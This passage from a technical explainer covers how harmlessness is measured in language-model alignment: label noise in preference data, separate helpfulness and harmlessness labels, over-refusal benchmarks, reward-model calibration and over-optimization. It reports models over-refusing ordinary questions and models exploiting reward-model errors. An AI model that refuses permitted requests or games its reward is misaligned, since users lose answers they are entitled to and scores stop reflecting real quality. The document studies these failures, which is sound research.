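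The "opposite" class, which makes up 38% of the pairs that remain, is a more plausible measure of labelling error but still an unreliable one, because GPT-4 makes mistakes and was answering a different question from the crowdworkers. A worker who preferred a useless answer to a helpful but slightly risky one was following the instructions, and GPT-4 could overrule that choice while following its own. Accuracy on the cleaned harmlessness set is also not comparable with accuracy on the original, because the cleaning changed both the pairs and the criterion.

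### What wrong labels do to ranking accuracy

Suppose that a share e of the test labels are wrong, and that errors are equally likely on every pair. A model orders a share a of the pairs correctly. It gets credit when both it and the label are right, and also when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

| Wrong labels (e) | Score of a perfect model | True rise from 80% to 90% shows as |
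|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80% to 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 74% to 82% |
| 25% | 75% | 65% to 70% |
| 37% | 63% | 57.8% to 60.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% to 50% |

If noise makes 25% of the labels wrong, a perfect model scores 75%, and every measured gain is half the true gain. A measured gain of 8 points would then mean a true gain of 16.

Solving the formula for a gives a corrected accuracy that depends heavily on e. A measured accuracy of 70% corresponds to a true accuracy of 83% if e is 20%, 90% if e is 25%, and 100% if e is 30%. The estimates of e for HH are too far apart for this correction to be much use.

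Wrong labels do less damage in training than in testing. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed 30% of the labels at random, and reward models trained on HH still reached 79% to 93% of their best accuracy. As long as most labels are right, random errors tend to cancel out over many examples. The models became less certain, predicting probabilities closer to 50%, but usually still ranked the two responses correctly. HH models became less certain sooner than models trained on some other datasets, which Shen and colleagues take as a hint that HH was noisier to begin with.

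A reward model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Bai and colleagues' largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on the crowdworkers' choices. A test that uses the crowdworkers' labels can't reveal this, because it counts the model as wrong whenever the model correctly disagrees with a worker.

### Scores above the ceiling

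If errors are random, no model can predict them, and only luck can lift a score above 1 − e. A score clearly above that ceiling means either that the estimate of e is too high or that the errors have a pattern which the model has learned. The second explanation is plausible for HH because its test pairs were held out from the same collection as its training pairs, so the same few prolific workers probably labelled much of both. A reward model can gain accuracy by learning these workers' habits, such as a fondness for apologies, even if those habits have nothing to do with harm.

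Bai and colleagues' final reward model scored 74% on test pairs from the early assistant, a set that again mixes helpfulness and harmlessness. That score is far above the ceiling of about 63% that would apply if the researchers' choices were the truth, and just below the 75% ceiling that would apply if 25% of labels were wrong. In the sample of about 320 comparisons, the workers' choices matched the reward model's more often than they matched the researchers'. As Bai and colleagues point out, this is expected when a model learns to predict particular people.

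The formula also fails if some pairs are more likely to be mislabelled than others, and Pan and colleagues argue that this is usually true of preference data. Wang and colleagues' results show how large the differences can be. They sorted validation pairs by their average margin across ten reward models and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

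The factor 1 − 2e then applies to each group separately. Treating GPT-4's labels as the truth, for illustration only, gives these figures:

| Pairs | Wrong labels | True gain of 10 points within the group shows as |
|---|---|---|
| Highest margins | 4.4% | +9.1 points |
| Margins near zero | 45.6% | +0.9 points |
| Lowest margins | 83.6% | −6.7 points |

The same improvement can show up almost in full, disappear, or look like a loss. A good reward model already orders most of the easy pairs correctly, so further improvement must come mainly from hard pairs, where it may hardly show. Conversely, a model that learned to copy the wrong labels in the last row's group, and so became 10 points less accurate there, would appear to gain 6.7 points.

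A measured gain of 8 points could come from a larger true improvement that random errors partly hide, or from a closer imitation of the annotators' mistakes. A researcher could tell these apart by collecting new labels from people who didn't label the original data. The researcher would need new labels only for the pairs that the old and new models order differently, because the other pairs contribute nothing to the gain.

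## What do separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness add?

HH's helpfulness and harmlessness labels are on different conversations, so no pair of responses has both. With decoupled labels, annotators judge the same two responses separately on each criterion. Researchers can then see when a response was less harmful only because it was less useful.

### How the labelling works

Researchers at Peking University developed the scheme over three projects. For *BeaverTails* (2023), Ji, Liu and colleagues collected 30,207 answers that Alpaca-7B wrote to 7,774 provocative questions. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. They read it together with its question, because a good answer can remove the risk in a dangerous question and a harmless phrase like "I agree!" becomes harmful after a bigoted one. They labelled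 an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any category, and they labelled 57% of the answers unsafe.

Annotators then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. In the harmlessness ranking, they had to place every safe answer above every unsafe one. In the helpfulness ranking, they had to ignore law and morality, so a more detailed and workable plan for a crime counted as more helpful.

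Dai and colleagues used the same two stages for Safe RLHF. In one of their examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other gives a fuller, better organised answer. The refusal is labelled safe and wins on harmlessness, while the other response is labelled harmful and wins on helpfulness, a split that a single overall label would not record.

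For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues expanded the list to 19 categories, including copyright and human trafficking, and added the three severity levels. Their annotators also gave single overall preferences, so other researchers can compare the two kinds of label on the same responses.

The two rankings are not fully separate. Under the BeaverTails instructions, a refusal that adds advice or facts counts as safer than a bare refusal, so useful content can also raise a response's harmlessness ranking. In a PKU-SafeRLHF example, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response explains how to use an intermediary, and the other recommends a lawyer. The annotators preferred the response recommending a lawyer on both criteria, although the bribery plan would rank higher under the BeaverTails rules for helpfulness.

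A safe label also doesn't mean an answer is correct. The BeaverTails instructions classify a completely wrong account of what happened on January 6th as safe, because the error has no bearing on personal safety, law or morality.

### A cost model with a meaningful zero

Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. They trained a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safe or harmful labels together. For one pair, its loss is:

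loss = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

Here C₁ is the cost of the response ranked more harmful, C₂ is the cost of the other response, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The sign s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the costs. The other two terms push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below zero.

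Dai and colleagues justify the extra terms by imagining a response on the border between safe and harmful, with a cost of 0. A harmful label then means a response is more harmful than this imaginary one, and a safe label means it is less harmful, so each label becomes one more comparison for the Bradley-Terry formula.

The effect is clearest for two responses that are both harmful. In this invented example, the costs differ by 2 in both rows:

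| Costs of the two responses | Pairwise term | Classification terms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and −3 | 0.13 | 4.36 | 4.49 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

The pairwise term is the same for both rows, because both rank the responses correctly. Only the classification terms penalise the model for placing two harmful responses on the safe side of zero. (The PKU-SafeRLHF paper prints the loss without its pairwise term, probably by mistake, since the text describes the classification terms as an addition to it.)

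Adding a constant to every score of an ordinary reward model doesn't change its predictions, but adding a constant to every cost changes which responses the cost model classifies as harmful. A cost of 2 is therefore a prediction about whether annotators would label that single response harmful. When Ji and colleagues compared costs with human safety grades for PKU-SafeRLHF, a cost of zero fell between the highest unsafe grade and the lowest safe one.

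An average cost can be negative even when some responses are harmful. If nine responses have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of 5, the mean is −4, but one response in ten is harmful. The share of responses with a cost above zero, rather than the mean, estimates the harmful-response rate.

Dai and colleagues faced the same problem in training. They wanted every response to have a cost of 0 or less, but this was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. In the second and third rounds they set the limit at −3 to leave a margin, though a single response could still have a cost above 0.

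### Do annotators agree more on separate questions?

To test the value of separate labels, Dai and colleagues also collected single overall preferences on responses from their first round. Annotators agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness labels and 66.53% of safety labels, but on only 61.65% of overall labels. The formula that converted HH's 63% agreement into an error rate of about 25% gives error rates of about 19%, 21% and 26%, respectively.

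This is reasonable evidence that people answer two narrow questions more consistently than one broad one. It is weaker evidence that the labels are more correct, because annotators can agree on a mistake. To give an overall label, annotators must also decide how much help justifies how much harm, and some of their disagreement may reflect real differences in values. With separate labels, the researchers make that decision instead when they set the limit on cost.

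The labelling rules may also have raised agreement. In BeaverTails, annotators saw the safety labels before they ranked the responses, and had to rank safe ones first. If Dai and colleagues kept this rule, the safety labels already determined the order of any pair with one safe and one harmful response. Their comparison also covers only first-round responses, which came from a model that gave harmful responses about half the time. Agreement could be lower for a safer model, whose responses differ less obviously in harm.

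As a second piece of evidence, Dai and colleagues report that researchers approved at least 90% of the decoupled labels they checked, but less than 80% of the overall labels. However, 90% was the minimum approval rate for accepting a batch of labels, so the higher figure may partly reflect the rejection of worse batches.

The BeaverTails project found that the order of the work matters too. In the first two weeks, annotators judged safety and ranked the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness in one pass. They often disagreed with the researchers about what counted as a harmless answer to a harmful question, and much of the ranking data was unusable. Agreement rose by about 15% after the project moved the safety judgment, which covers 14 categories of harm, into its own stage. Annotators had already been ranking helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so the improvement came from a clearer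 definition of harm.

In PKU-SafeRLHF, crowdworkers and researchers agreed 83.8% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the earlier ones, because annotators saw GPT-4's recommended labels and its reasons before they decided. People who follow the same suggestion will agree more often, even when the suggestion is wrong.

Dai and colleagues also trained a model on the overall labels, and its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. But they trained that model with conventional RLHF, without a cost model or a limit on cost, so the labels were not the only difference. The same problem affects the PKU-SafeRLHF win rates for single and separate labels.

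### What two win rates leave out

Reporting helpfulness and harmlessness separately can reveal a trade-off that a harmlessness score alone would hide. In the BeaverTails project, training with a limit on the harm score (called "cost") lowered Alpaca-7B's mean harm score from 1.04 to −10.25, the best result of the three models compared. It also lowered the mean helpfulness reward from −17.50 to −24.93, the worst of the three. Part of that fall may be desirable, since the reward model learned from rankings that favour workable crime plans.

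When a model improves on both criteria, two separate figures don't show whether it improved on the same prompts. Suppose a new model wins on helpfulness for 80% of prompts and on harmlessness for 80%, with no ties. It wins on both for 80% of prompts if it loses on the same prompts for each criterion, but for only 60% if the losses are all on different prompts.

| Result for the new model | Least overlap | Independent | Most overlap |
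|---|---|---|---|
| Wins on both | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| Wins only on harmlessness | 20% | 16% | 0% |
| Wins only on helpfulness | 20% | 16% | 0% |
| Loses on both | 0% | 4% | 20% |

The share of prompts on which a model wins on both helpfulness and harmlessness is at least the sum of its two win rates minus 100%, and at most the smaller of the two. This range widens as the rates fall towards 50%. Alpaca2 trained on BeaverTails had win rates of 78.7% on helpfulness and 63.8% on harmlessness. If those figures cover the same prompts and ties are ignored, it may have won on both for anywhere from 42.5% to 63.8% of prompts.

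Refusals can account for the prompts on which a model wins only on harmlessness. Suppose the new model refuses the 20% of prompts in the second row of the table. If those prompts ask for poison recipes, the refusals are an improvement. If they ask how to get rid of a wasps' nest, and the old model's answers were safe, users have lost useful answers with no gain in safety. A judge who must pick the less harmful response may still choose the refusal, because it contains nothing that could hurt anyone. The win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness are both 80% in either case.

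### Better scores, more refusals

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, found a case in which two scores did not reveal refusals. They trained some models on PKU-SafeRLHF's separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and others on the same labels reversed. They subtracted each reversed model's parameters from its counterpart's to get one "preference vector" for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, then added both vectors to the original model.

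They built the vectors once with DPO and once with reinforcement learning. A reward model scored helpfulness, and the negative of a cost model's score measured harmlessness. To measure over-refusal, they asked 817 ordinary factual questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 for no refusal to 1 for complete refusal.

| Model | Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean refusal rating |
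|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | DPO | 1.385 | 3.585 | 0.164 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 1.888 | 5.475 | 0.707 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 2.003 | 3.250 | 0.101 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 2.474 | 5.926 | 0.698 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 1.342 | 2.465 | 0.263 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.317 | 3.110 | 0.825 |

For both Llama models, reinforcement learning raised the scores on both criteria, so a paper that reported only those scores would have shown a clear improvement. But it also made the refusal ratings four to seven times as high. The helpfulness score did not reflect this increase, even though about a third of its prompts also came from TruthfulQA.

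GPT-4o could give intermediate refusal ratings to evasive or partial answers, so an average of 0.698 doesn't mean that the model refused 69.8% of the questions. But the differences are too large for intermediate ratings to explain easily. Liang and colleagues suspect that heavy optimisation for harmlessness taught the models to earn high scores with overcautious answers.

### Measuring both criteria together

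One remedy is to judge both criteria on every prompt and report all four outcomes, as in the table of 80% win rates. Another is to report the share of responses that are both safe and helpful by a fixed standard, as Li and colleagues did with their "satisfactory" label.

Yuan and colleagues use a different measure, which they call "helpfulness given safe output". A grading model first labels each response safe or unsafe, then rates its helpfulness from 1 to 4. The average includes only safe responses, so a model gets no credit for a useful but dangerous answer. They report this average separately for benign, malicious and dual-use prompts. A dual-use prompt looks legitimate, but a detailed enough answer could help someone do harm.

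This average should also be reported with the share of responses that are safe, because it can fall when a model becomes safer. For example, an old model might answer 60 of 100 prompts safely, with an average helpfulness of 3.5, and the other 40 unsafely. A new model answers the same 60 equally well and gives safe but less useful answers, rated 2, to the other 40. The average helpfulness of its safe answers is then 2.9, although none of the answers that were already safe got worse.

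### Counting refusals of safe requests

Over-refusal needs its own test because measures of harm can't detect it. In a typical case from *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), a model refuses to explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty because the question contains the word "kill". *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that the harm classifier Llama Guard 3 would correctly label such a refusal safe. The paper therefore uses the classifier to detect harmful responses and a list of refusal phrases to detect over-refusal.

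XSTest is now too easy to reveal differences between some recent models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) screened six models, which refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts. The same models refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set of safe requests designed to provoke refusals. A good XSTest result for one of these models is therefore weak evidence that it no longer over-refuses.

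A refusal may come from a separate classifier rather than the model. On OR-Bench-Hard, another difficult set, a classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Users would see 23.6% of the prompts refused, but retraining the model could remove only the 6.2%.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) includes indirect refusals, in which a model offers alternatives without answering the question. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale, from a direct answer to a refusal that scolds the user or rejects even safe related requests. A response that declines the exact request but offers a useful alternative gets a 2. Under the first paper's definition, the same response would count as a refusal, just as a blunt "no" would.

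### Safe completions

OpenAI's method for GPT-5, which Yuan and colleagues call safe completions, aims for more of these intermediate responses. Their main example is a request for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a pyrotechnic mixture from 25 metres away. The refusal-trained o3 gave full technical details, but refused when they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording. GPT-5 withheld the details even for the innocent wording, and instead pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

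The training has two stages. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, each response gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both from 0 to 1, and its reward is their product:

reward = h × s

A response counts as helpful if it does what the user asked or if it supports the user's goals in another way, for example through a well-explained refusal. These invented scores show how the product works:

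| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Full answer with a minor violation | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Helpfulness cannot make up for a safety score of zero, and a bare refusal earns little reward. The last row shows the risk that a minor violation can still earn more than a safe alternative if it lowers the safety score only slightly.

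Yuan and colleagues found that this training made a model safer on dual-use prompts than refusal training did. It also made the model more helpful, but a harmlessness win rate could miss much of that gain, since a bare refusal and a refusal with good alternatives may be equally harmless. Checking answers against a list of refusal phrases would miss it too. For example, GPT-5's answer about the pyrotechnic mixture would count as an ordinary refusal because it begins with "Sorry" and says it can't help with the details.

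### When refusal is the right answer

A lower refusal rate is an improvement only if the model should answer the requests it no longer refuses. Under OpenAI's policy, a model should refuse a user who says they want to blow up a building, even if the requested information would otherwise be allowed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) therefore keeps the model's decisions about when to refuse and changes only how it refuses, by adding explanations and constructive alternatives. If a helpfulness score ignores harm, as the BeaverTails ranking does, a model can lose points for refusing correctly.

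Refusals of harmful requests therefore need to be reported next to refusals of safe ones. Otherwise, a model could score perfectly by refusing everything, including every safe request. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test for models that take spoken requests, reports both rates and a combined score. Gemini 2.5 refused an average of 66.2% of the safe requests, but that figure alone can't show whether it was good at refusing harmful ones.

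Even with both rates, someone has to decide which requests are safe. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* counts any refusal of a benign task, such as translation or rephrasing, as over-refusal, however harmful the text involved. By that definition, a model that refuses to translate bomb-making instructions has made a mistake, but a developer worried about weapons might want that refusal. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that intent is similarly hard to judge from a prompt such as "exploit this buffer overflow", which could come from a criminal or from someone testing their own software.

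## What does a higher reward-model score show?

A paper may report that a language model's responses get higher reward-model scores after training, or that a model puts more held-out response pairs in the labelled order. Higher scores are evidence of less harm only if the reward model still judges the new responses as people would. Ordering more pairs as labelled may not make the language model's own responses any safer.

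### What a point of score is worth

A reward-model score has no natural zero, and ranking accuracy doesn't determine its unit. Multiplying every score by ten keeps every pair in the same order, so accuracy stays the same. But a lead of 1 becomes a lead of 10, and the predicted chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred rises from 73% to over 99.99%.

A unit of reward-model score is meaningful only if the model is calibrated, which means that its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each response. To check this, researchers group held-out pairs of responses by their difference in score. When the difference is 1, for example, people should choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time.

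Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning people chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than predicted. Neither result is for harmlessness alone.

If the reward model is calibrated, a gain in score predicts how often people will prefer the new responses. For example, if a new model's responses all score 1 point higher than the old model's, people should prefer them about 73% of the time. Like any win rate, this figure doesn't measure how often either model does harm.

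The size of the unit also depends on label noise. If 25% of labels are wrong at random, a perfectly calibrated reward model never predicts a label with more than 75% confidence, which corresponds to a lead of 1.1. If 10% are wrong, the largest lead is 2.2. The same improvement in a language model can therefore produce a smaller gain in score when the labels are noisier.

Good calibration doesn't show that the labels are good, either. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities fell from 0.183 to 0.086, probably because the original reward model was overconfident and the noise made its predictions less extreme.

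Calibration also holds only for responses like those in the test. Bai and colleagues' final reward model ranked 74% of pairs correctly when the responses came from the early assistant, 70% when an earlier reward model had picked them as the best of several drafts, and 67% when they came from models trained with RLHF. Training moves a language model towards responses that the reward model ranks less accurately.

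This shift was large for harmlessness. At an earlier stage of the project, the trained model's average harmlessness score reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. Many of the models at that stage also over-refused.

Bai and colleagues also converted the gains in helpfulness score during training into predicted Elo gains, then compared these with crowdworkers' choices between the same models. The predicted gains were substantially too large. Much of the error arose because the scores covered single responses to existing conversations, while the workers held whole conversations with the models. The rest came from errors in the reward model itself.

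On a separate set of conversations with other AI systems, the reward models gave significantly lower scores to responses that people had labelled harmful. The reward models had therefore learned something about harm that applied beyond their own data.

### Testing one half of the data against the other

New human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so Bai and colleagues also tried a check that didn't need them. They split their existing helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained language models to score well on one reward model and scored them with the other. To make the two scales comparable, they subtracted each reward model's average score on a held-out set from its scores.

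The reward model used for training and the one used for testing gave closely matching scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the training reward model gave higher scores, which suggests that the language model had begun to exploit errors specific to that reward model. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. Responses were at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), so the experiment provides little evidence about long answers.

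This check can't detect errors that both reward models share. Each score can be written as a sum:

training score = Q + S + N₁

test score = Q + S + N₂

Here Q is the response's real quality, S is the error that both halves of the data teach, and N₁ and N₂ are errors specific to each half. This invented example shows how the parts might change during training:

| Part of the score | Change in training score | Change in test score |
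|---|---|---|
| Real quality | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Shared error | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Error specific to one half | +0.5 | 0 |
| Total | +2.0 | +1.5 |

The difference of 0.5 between the totals shows the error specific to the training half. But two thirds of the gain in test score is also error, and comparing the two halves can't detect it.

In HH, the two halves of the data are likely to share errors. About 20 people produced most of the data without a definition of harm, and the responses came from a few closely related models. If those workers preferred apologies, a reward model trained on either half would learn to score apologies higher. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their two reward models may fail in the same ways.

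They also give an example of an error that both halves of the data could easily share. On a separate test, their reward models strongly preferred a fluent but inaccurate account of US presidential elections to an honest "I don't know". The researchers hadn't expected the crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, so neither half would reliably have taught a reward model to penalise such mistakes.

### The evaluators for Safe RLHF

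For quick evaluations of Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues used a "unified" reward model and a "unified" cost model, both trained on equal amounts of data from the project's three rounds. They didn't use these two models to train the language models, so training couldn't directly exploit them. But the unified models learned from the same collection of labels as the reward and cost models used in training. This check is therefore less independent than Bai and colleagues' experiment, where the two halves of the data shared no comparisons.

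On held-out data from the same project, the unified cost model ranked 70.44% of pairs the same way the annotators did and correctly classified 85.83% of responses as safe or harmful. Only the second figure is directly relevant to how many responses are harmful.

The cost model's error rate of about 14% on the test data is nearly six times the 2.45% of Beaver-v3's responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful. The model can't measure so low a rate unless it makes far fewer mistakes on safe responses than on the test data as a whole. Its scores show that responses moved towards the safe side during training, but the 2.45% figure comes from the crowdworkers' labels.

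### Over-optimization

Training can keep raising the score after real quality has stopped improving or begun to fall, which researchers call over-optimization. This happens because training for high scores also favors responses that the reward model overrates.

Suppose a reward model orders all responses correctly except for one harmful kind, which makes up 0.1% of what the language model writes and always gets the top score. The reward model still orders about 99.8% of random pairs correctly. In best-of-N sampling, the language model drafts N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This turns the rare error into a common one:

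| Drafts per prompt (N) | Chance of picking a harmful response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 8,192 | 99.97% |

The average score rises with every row. Reinforcement learning carries a similar risk, because it makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using one reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on its judgements and optimised against the proxies. They used KL divergence to measure how far the responses had moved from the original model's. For best-of-N sampling, it is roughly ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 drafts and 5.9 for 1,000.

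The gold score first rose in proportion to the square root of the divergence, then fell while the proxy scores kept rising. A developer who sees only a proxy score therefore can't tell whether the model is still improving. Later work found a similar rise and fall with DPO, which has no separate reward model.

More preference data delays the problem, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the real gain in a simplified model of training:

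gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, σ is the spread of real quality among responses, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. K sets the limit until it exceeds the logarithm. After that, further optimisation can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

If p is 1, the data limit the gain to 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by 37%.

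Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of training data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses per prompt. When the labels matched the gold scores exactly, the best gold score rose almost exactly as predicted, and the square root of ln M explained 97% to 99% of its variation. The fit was slightly weaker when about a third of the labels were wrong.

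These results describe how well a proxy can imitate another reward model rather than human judgement. The prompts covered general topics such as code and mathematics, and Aouad and colleagues selected responses instead of training a language model. They also used the gold scores to find the best number of drafts for each proxy. A developer without a gold model would need fresh human judgements to do the same.

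Other researchers have reduced over-optimization by combining several reward models or by giving lower scores to responses whose quality is uncertain. But if the reward models were trained on the same labels, they may make the same mistakes.

### A guarantee about cost

Some researchers attach a statistical guarantee to a learned cost. The method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* builds on Safe RLHF and adds a final test. It sets some prompts aside before training. Afterwards, the trained model answers them, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost:

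upper bound = mean cost + t × s/√m

Here m is the number of answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t depends on how much risk of error the developer accepts. If the bound is zero or less, the method releases the model. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

For example, suppose 1,000 answers have a mean cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 4. If the developer accepts a 10% risk, t is about 1.28 and the bound is −0.34, so the model passes.

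The paper proves that the chance of releasing an "unsafe" model is no higher than the accepted risk, assuming that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples. The guarantee also requires users' prompts to resemble those in the test, and the paper notes that new kinds of attack could weaken it.

But "unsafe" here means only that the average learned cost is above the chosen limit. The average can be low even if some responses are very harmful, and the cost model can be wrong about which responses are harmful.

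The method's training loss also doesn't determine where zero lies, because the method learns only from pairs and leaves out the extra loss terms that fix the zero of Safe RLHF's cost model. Adding 0.4 to every cost would leave the loss and ranking accuracy unchanged, but it would raise the bound in the example from −0.34 to 0.06, so the same language model would fail.

In 30 trials with a small model and an accepted risk of 10%, the method never released a model that was unsafe by this definition. The trials support the statistics, but they can't validate the cost model because its scores were used to decide which models were safe. The paper's separate comparisons by GPT-4 provide some evidence about harm itself. A developer could get a more meaningful guarantee from the same kind of test by having people label the answers and bounding the rate of harmful ones.

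### Do more accurate reward models train better language models?

The evidence is mixed. RewardBench is a widely used test of how accurately reward models rank paired responses. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse language models after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. One of its six parts tests whether the model favours compliance or refusal when each is appropriate. Scores correlated strongly with results from best-of-N sampling.

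For reinforcement learning, the scores were helpful but not enough to choose a reward model. Malik and colleagues found that results could drop significantly if the reward model and the language model didn't come from the same lineage. A developer who picks the reward model with the highest accuracy may therefore end up with a worse language model.

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response it scores higher, while reinforcement learning also uses the size of the difference. A test on random pairs will rarely include the unusual responses that over-optimization exploits.

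### When the language model ranks the pairs

For a language model trained with DPO, researchers compute ranking accuracy either from the model's own probabilities or from the ratios in the DPO formula. The two methods can rank the same pair differently, because the ratios measure only how much training has changed the probabilities.

Suppose the original model is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one. Gaps of this size are possible because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training reduces the ratio to e⁶ (about 400). The pair now counts as correct by the DPO ratios, although the model is still about 400 times as likely to write the rejected response.

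Chen and colleagues prefer to compare the probabilities themselves, because those determine which responses people receive. They show that DPO gets a pair right by this standard only when its loss on the pair falls to −log σ(βc) or lower, where σ is the function 1 / (1 + e^−x), β is the constant in the DPO formula, and c is the logarithm of the original ratio. In the example, c is 10, so if β is 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.31. Lowering the ratio to e⁶ reduces the loss only to 0.51.

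In practice, DPO rarely corrects such pairs. Chen and colleagues trained a Pythia 2.8B model on HH and stopped when its held-out loss was lowest. By then, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs it had initially misranked. Most of the fall in loss came from widening the gap on pairs it already ranked correctly.

However, low ranking accuracy doesn't prove that training failed. Bai and colleagues measured how often their final model assigned a higher average log-probability per token to the less harmful response in held-out pairs. This accuracy did not seem to improve during RLHF. Yet crowdworkers judged models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness to be much less harmful than those trained for helpfulness alone.

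### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

A model can also rank its training pairs better while its behaviour gets worse. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tried to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not. The researchers ranked refusals above other responses, used a reward model to break ties, and trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

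The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

DPO rewards a wider gap between two responses, but it doesn't require the preferred one to become more likely. Both can lose probability, which must then go to something else. In over 70% of the researchers' pairs, both responses were refusals. These invented probabilities show what can happen:

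| Response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred refusal | 40% | 20% |
| Rejected refusal | 40% | 2% |
| Harmful answer | 20% | 78% |

Before training, the preferred refusal was as likely as the rejected one. After training, it is ten times as likely, so the DPO loss falls and the pair is in the right order. But the total chance of a refusal has dropped from 80% to 22%.

Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, and it can happen even with one-word answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

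They trace this to the way a language model represents words as vectors, or lists of numbers. In this example, training favours words whose vectors point in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The subtraction can cancel much of the negative meaning the two words share, leaving a direction closer to "Yes". Longer responses show a comparable effect when the model's internal representations of the two texts are similar.

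The researchers tested three remedies. Adding a loss term that rewards the preferred response's own probability prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose responses differed most in the model's internal representations raised refusals further. Training on human-labelled responses from a variety of models also avoided the problem.

The modified form of DPO in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later produced a much safer model than ordinary DPO did. Ordinary DPO doesn't always reduce refusals. Chehbouni and colleagues' small models refused far more unsafe requests after training on all of HH, but they had first learned to imitate the preferred responses. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, pairs in which neither response was a refusal also caused refusals to fall, and harmlessness datasets contain many pairs in which both responses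 are harmful. Measuring the refusal rate on newly written responses would reveal a drop in refusals that might not show up in ranking accuracy.

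## What do judge models respond to besides harm?

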